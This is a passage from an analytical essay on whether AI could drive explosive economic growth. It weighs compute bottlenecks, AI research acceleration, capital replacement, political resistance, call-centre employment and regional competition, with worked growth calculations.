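AI research also needs experiments, though it doesn't have to wait for colliders to be built. Researchers test an idea by training models with it, which uses computing power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the final version of Davidson's report, later argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI systems with the abilities of human researchers could compress a decade of progress in AI software into a year or less. He accepted that computing power for experiments would be scarce, so a millionfold increase in research effort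 would not make progress a million times faster. But he found it hard to imagine that the AI researchers could not use the same computing power at least ten times as well as people do.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic economic model, the two are substitutes, so a large supply of AI researchers could greatly speed up progress without more chips. In a second version, they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, which means that experiments at that scale need more computing power. The two then became complements, and a shortage of chips would hold progress back. With data on only four companies, they could not settle which version is right.

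Evidence from 2026 supports part of Aschenbrenner's prediction. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. By their measure, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

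This improvement is relevant to Jones's objection because researchers who choose experiments better need fewer of them. If the same gain applied to every field and experiments were the only limit, growth would rise from 2% to 4.6%. But in AI research, a poorly chosen experiment usually wastes hours or days of computing, and researchers can quickly try again. TasteVal does not test whether a model would choose experiments equally well when each result takes years.

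### AI researchers in late 2026

In 2021 Jones wrote that he did not see machine learning coming close to taking over general cognitive functions, which he thought would require big advances in a different kind of AI. Today's leading systems still rely on machine learning, and in mathematics they have gone far beyond what he expected. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved during six months of AI results, more than were resolved in the 33 years to 2025. In November an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in quantum computing, on the third day of its run.

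These proofs are strong evidence against Jones's doubt about reasoning. They are much weaker evidence against his doubt about experiments, because mathematicians don't need new facts about the world, and a computer can often check a proof. People had also failed to solve these problems for decades, so AI has at least partly overcome the difficulty of finding new ideas in this field. It is unknown whether the remaining problems will become harder for AI as quickly as they did for people.

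AI companies' own research is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models. People still choose the tasks and do the longer ones, so the 46% figure does not measure the share of research that AI does.

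METR, an independent evaluator, looked at the pace of progress instead. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. This is the best evidence so far that the loop inside computing has begun to work, but it covers one company and tasks with clear goals, in a field where φ is probably high. A doubling across all research would raise productivity growth from about 2% to 4%.

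Computing capacity has continued to grow faster than the 93% a year in the calculation for φ = −2.1. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. In November it estimated that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold over the year to mid-2026, though it expected growth to slow. These figures measure the supply of computing, much of which serves customers. They would equal growth in research effort only if a constant share of computing went to research and AI could do every part of that research.

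Most research outside computing still depends on laboratories, prototypes, field trials and patients. Economists could measure AI's effect on all of it by repeating Bloom and colleagues' calculation with AI included in research effort, and comparing the result with productivity growth. A large effect would be easy to see. If AI could do all research and made total research effort grow by 93% a year, then at φ = −2.1 productivity growth would rise from 1.4% to about 13% within three years, plus the time firms took to adopt the new technology.

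## Institutions, displaced workers and the replacement of old capital

Jones raises three objections about how economies adopt new technology. Rebuilding the economy's equipment and skills at the pace of explosive growth would be very costly. People who stood to lose from the change would try to stop it. Bad government also keeps most countries from making full use of even existing technology. Davidson mainly answers that growth would explode even if only one region allowed it.

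### Rebuilding every two and a half years

At 30% growth, productivity doubles about every two and a half years, and Jones thinks this would almost surely require new equipment. The change from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and trained crews, and left little use for stables and coach drivers. He imagines the next change might be a cheap underground railway that crosses the United States in a minute. Even if engineers could design one, the tunnels would still have to be built, and the old planes, airlines and pilots would lose their value.

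When capital is worth three times annual output and 5% of it wears out each year, even investing all output would make capital grow by only about 28% a year. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that produce far more for their cost than today's do, perhaps because they run day and night without staff. If machines produced output equal to their own value each year, investing 35% of output would be enough for 30% growth. But if inventions also made a tenth of all machines worthless each year, growth would fall to 20%, and restoring it to 30% would require investing 45% of output.

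Old capital also matters less when growth is fast, because it makes up a smaller share of the total. If 5% of capital wears out each year, equipment less than two and a half years old makes up 18% of the total when capital grows by 3% a year, and 54% when it grows by 30%. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* adds that a fast-growing automated economy would build cheaper, shorter-lived capital, so there would be less to discard.

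Building factories also takes time. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. At 30% growth, the economy would expand by 69% during a two-year build. Growth would be even slower at the start, because today's economy makes few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models American industry and finds that energy production could not double within two years of full automation, even if firms reinvested everything beyond today's level of consumption. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, writing in AI Frontiers, expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, which is growth of 19% a year, then 41%. These models cover what factories could physically do and leave out lawsuits and retraining.

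Skills may be harder to replace than machines. A doctor can train for ten years, in which time an economy growing by 30% a year would double nearly four times. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson points out that people already run businesses that grow this fast. But such a business hires workers others have trained and buys from suppliers that already exist. A whole economy can't do this unless AI provides the skills.

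### Forty years to electrify a factory

Factory owners were slow to adopt electricity for much the reason Jones gives. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and only about half in 1919. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David traced the delay to the design of existing factories. Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from a central shaft, and many were built several storeys high around it. The largest gains came when firms built single-storey plants with a motor on each machine, but few owners wanted to replace buildings that were still sound. Steam had taken even longer to have its largest effect. Nicholas Crafts found that it contributed most to British productivity growth after 1850, some eighty years after James Watt patented his engine.

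AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because much of it is software. In Asterisk, Besiroglu argues that earlier machines automated small parts of production and required expensive changes to the rest, whereas an AI that could do whatever a person can might take over many tasks at once. Binder likewise compares the arrival of AI to that of skilled workers, who fit into existing firms, and notes that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. However, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention where mistakes endanger people.

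Surveys support both sides. The US Census Bureau found that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, which is very fast compared with the adoption of electricity. But firms can use AI without reorganising around it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to pay records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, and the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Their data end in 2024, when chatbots were far less capable than today's agents.

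### The doctor's signature

Political resistance could stop a change that would otherwise be profitable. Jones expects aeroplane owners, pilots, doctors and lawyers to try to block whatever would make them redundant. He also doubts that governments would soon dismiss most of their own staff, who often belong to powerful unions.

Some groups have already succeeded in limiting automation. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike in 2024, partly over automation, and their current contract keeps fully automated equipment out of the ports until 2030. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing psychotherapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mention bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Clancy,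 writing in Asterisk, also lists planning permission, drug approval and the licences that even plumbers and cosmetologists need as obstacles. He doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but thinks that together with many other small obstacles they probably would.

Davidson suggested that AI could do most of the work in professions such as medicine while a qualified person gave legal approval. How much that person limits output depends on what the law requires. Suppose a consultation takes a doctor 20 minutes. If AI does everything except a one-minute signature, each doctor can see 20 times as many patients, which is enough for 11 years of growth at 30%. But doctors whom patients can sue for the AI's mistakes have good reason to spend ten minutes checking its reasoning. Each doctor can then see only twice as many patients, which is enough for less than three years of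 growth at that rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call compulsory supervision an artificial bottleneck. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the gains would be enormous and the restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere for decades. Besiroglu also estimates that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train now would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and governments would struggle to stop people from making one. This is a strong argument against controls on building AI but a weaker one against rules on using it, because hospitals and airlines cannot operate in secret, however cheap the software is.

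Besiroglu thinks workers might also lose the political power to defend such rules as their labour loses its value. Clancy answers that this assumes AI is already very powerful. If licences and permits keep AI from transforming the economy, the expected pressure to remove them may never build up.

### Call centres since 2023

Call centres are a useful test because software can do much of the work, few rules require a licensed person, and there is little equipment to scrap. Caelan Wilkie-Rogers reports in Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, the first such falls since at least 2009.

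Employment is falling by about 2% a year, a pace at which it would take over thirty years to halve. But the decline is getting steeper, and firms expect more. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a study in which AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. If every call centre had made that gain and demand had stayed the same, employment would have fallen by 13%.

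In the Philippines, contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who believes that AI is fuelling the industry's expansion overseas. Employment in the industry could still have fallen worldwide, beginning in rich countries, since some of the work may have moved to the Philippines while AI replaced other work.

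People who lose these jobs bear part of the adjustment cost. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who move take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into growing fields such as technical support or software, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.

Outside call centres, there are few signs of displacement. The Straits Times reports that in June 2026 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment. A Stanford study in August found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had lagged in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because firms were hiring fewer of them, but its results do not show that AI was the cause. None of these figures shows whether displacement is limited because institutions are slow or because AI still can't do the whole job.

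### Technology that poor countries already have

Jones explained his third objection most fully after Davidson suggested, as he had to Vollrath, that everyone might come to live like today's rich. Jones replied that this was a different subject. Growth theory is mostly about the technological frontier, while the main fact about economic development is that most countries are far behind it. Average income in the United States is about 100 times that in the very poorest countries, even though the technology is available to copy. Economists typically blame the gap on insecure property rights, unenforceable contracts, corruption and conflict, and Jones had seen no argument that AI would solve these problems.

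Davidson answered that poor countries also lack skills, which AI could supply directly. As evidence, he said that skilled migrants and expatriates who move to poor countries earn nearly as much as they would in rich ones. He cited no source, and expatriates' pay may reflect what foreign employers must offer to attract them.

People who move from poor countries to rich ones provide better evidence. Lutz Hendricks and Todd Schoellman (2018) compared immigrants' wages before and after they came to the United States. If poor countries were poor only because of their institutions and equipment, a migrant's pay should have risen by the whole gap in output per worker. It rose by less than half of that, and Hendricks and Schoellman concluded that skills account for about 60% of income gaps. Educated migrants gained least, which fits Davidson's claim that skilled people earn relatively well in poor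 countries.

Jones's research supports Davidson here too. In 2014 he argued that skills could explain much more of the income gaps between countries than economists had thought, perhaps because skilled workers in rich countries have more advanced knowledge. Francesco Caselli and Antonio Ciccone replied that better technology or institutions might instead explain why those workers are so productive. If Jones was right, AI could supply much of what poor countries lack.

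The possible gain is still limited. If skills account for 60% of the sixfold gap between American and average world income on a log scale, supplying them would raise world income by a factor of 6^0.6, or about three, which equals about four years of growth at 30%. A country with a hundredth of American income would become about 16 times richer but still have only about a sixth of American income. In addition, skilled people in poor countries earn well partly because their skills are scarce, and AI would end that scarcity.

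Governance could therefore block most catch-up growth without preventing explosive growth at the frontier. Suppose countries that produce half of GWP start to grow by 40% a year, while the others continue at 3%. GWP growth starts at 21.5% and passes 30% within four years, because the fast-growing countries soon produce most of GWP.

### One permissive region

Davidson applied similar reasoning to political resistance. He argued that if just one region let AI and robots automate its economy, its output would grow explosively, and other regions would either follow or end up with a small share of GWP. The table shows how long GWP growth would take to reach 30% if no other region followed and the rest of the world grew by 3% a year.

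| Region's initial share of GWP | Region grows 40% a year | Region grows 50% a year | Region doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (roughly Saudi Arabia) | 18 years | 13 years | 5–6 years |
| 5% | 13 years | 9 years | 3 years |
| 25% (roughly the United States) | 7 years | 4 years | Less than a year |

These periods are short but involve a great deal of growth. In the first case, an economy the size of Saudi Arabia's would have to grow about 450-fold, until it produced nearly three times as much as the rest of the world. It would need chips, energy, materials and customers on that scale, as well as the consent of its own people and of foreign powers.

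Chips are the hardest to get. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson himself notes that no country can make advanced semiconductors alone without a huge loss of productivity. Foreign governments can also withhold the AI, so a small country that relied on imported models could lose its new workforce within hours. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours.

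Energy and minerals would probably slow growth without stopping it. Binder calculates that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ores would make little difference. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that used solar and nuclear power instead would double about every two years. But these figures are for an economy with access to the whole world's deposits. A single region would have to import whatever it lacked.

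A smaller region would have to export to pay for its imports, and workers displaced by those exports could vote for restrictions in the countries that bought them. Philippine call centres already face this problem. American legislators from both parties have proposed a Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and according to The Straits Times, clients may postpone expansion before any law takes effect. A region as large as the United States or China would depend less on foreign customers, because its machines could mostly build more machines for use at home.

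A government might be able to afford to compensate its displaced workers in return for their consent. Suppose these workers had earned 60% of a region's income and the government promised to keep paying them that amount indefinitely. If output grew by 30% a year, the cost would fall to 16% of output after five years and about 4% after ten. But workers would have to believe the promise before the growth arrived. Governments that need less consent may move first. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes might achieve industrial dominance even if other countries developed the AI first.

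Of his premises, Davidson has tested the one about foreign interference least, since his later essay deliberately leaves out military intervention. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start and others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strict embargo. Binder observes that when an economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. A rival that understood this would have a strong reason to act early.

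Davidson's other possibility, that the rest of the world copies the pioneer, has better support. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers took out machines, workers and blueprints from the 1780s, and the government gave up in the 1840s. Davidson now expects a lot of copying by default, partly because competing American AI companies would sell their services to, say, German factories. He thinks a leader could leave the others behind only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

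Binder is confident that some government would allow full automation: "Someone would say yes." If 20 countries each had an independent 10% chance of allowing it, the probability that at least one would is 88%. But perhaps only three candidates pass the tests above: the United States, China and a bloc of allies. On the same assumptions, the probability for three is 27%. Rivalry would raise it, since each would fear that another might go first, and an agreement among them would lower it.

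### When a delay becomes permanent

Davidson grants that political resistance "could delay things significantly", but he denies that it would prevent explosive growth permanently. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, given that nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. They are right that a single delay would matter little to a forecast that runs to 2100. If AI able to replace workers arrived in 2040 and governments held it back for 20 years, explosive growth could still begin in the 2060s.

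A delay matters more if AI can bring only a limited gain. An economy that becomes 20 times as productive over 11 years grows by about 30% a year. If rules and slow retraining spread the same gain over 40 years, it grows by less than 8% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive growth.

Delays that recur can also hold growth down for good. Suppose the machines in an automated economy could double their number every year, as in Binder's estimate, but each new one had to wait for a permit after investors had paid for it. If r is the growth rate without the wait, g the rate with it, both compounded continuously, and T the wait in years, then

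g·e^(g·T) = r

| Wait for each new machine | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 year | 56% |
| 3 years | 34% |
| 5 years | 25% |
| 10 years | 16% |

A rule requiring a five-year wait every time keeps growth below 30% for as long as the rule lasts, whereas a single five-year moratorium would only delay explosive growth.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They also think people who point to bottlenecks often fail to consider whether those bottlenecks could be eased. If clinical trials hold back new drugs, for example, they ask whether regulators could speed up the trials, perhaps by replacing some tests with simulations. Congress made a similar reform in 2023, when it set a two-year limit on full environmental reviews of major federal projects, which had taken four and a half years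 on average in the 2010s. If every new machine needed such a review, the reform would raise growth in this example from 27% to 41%.
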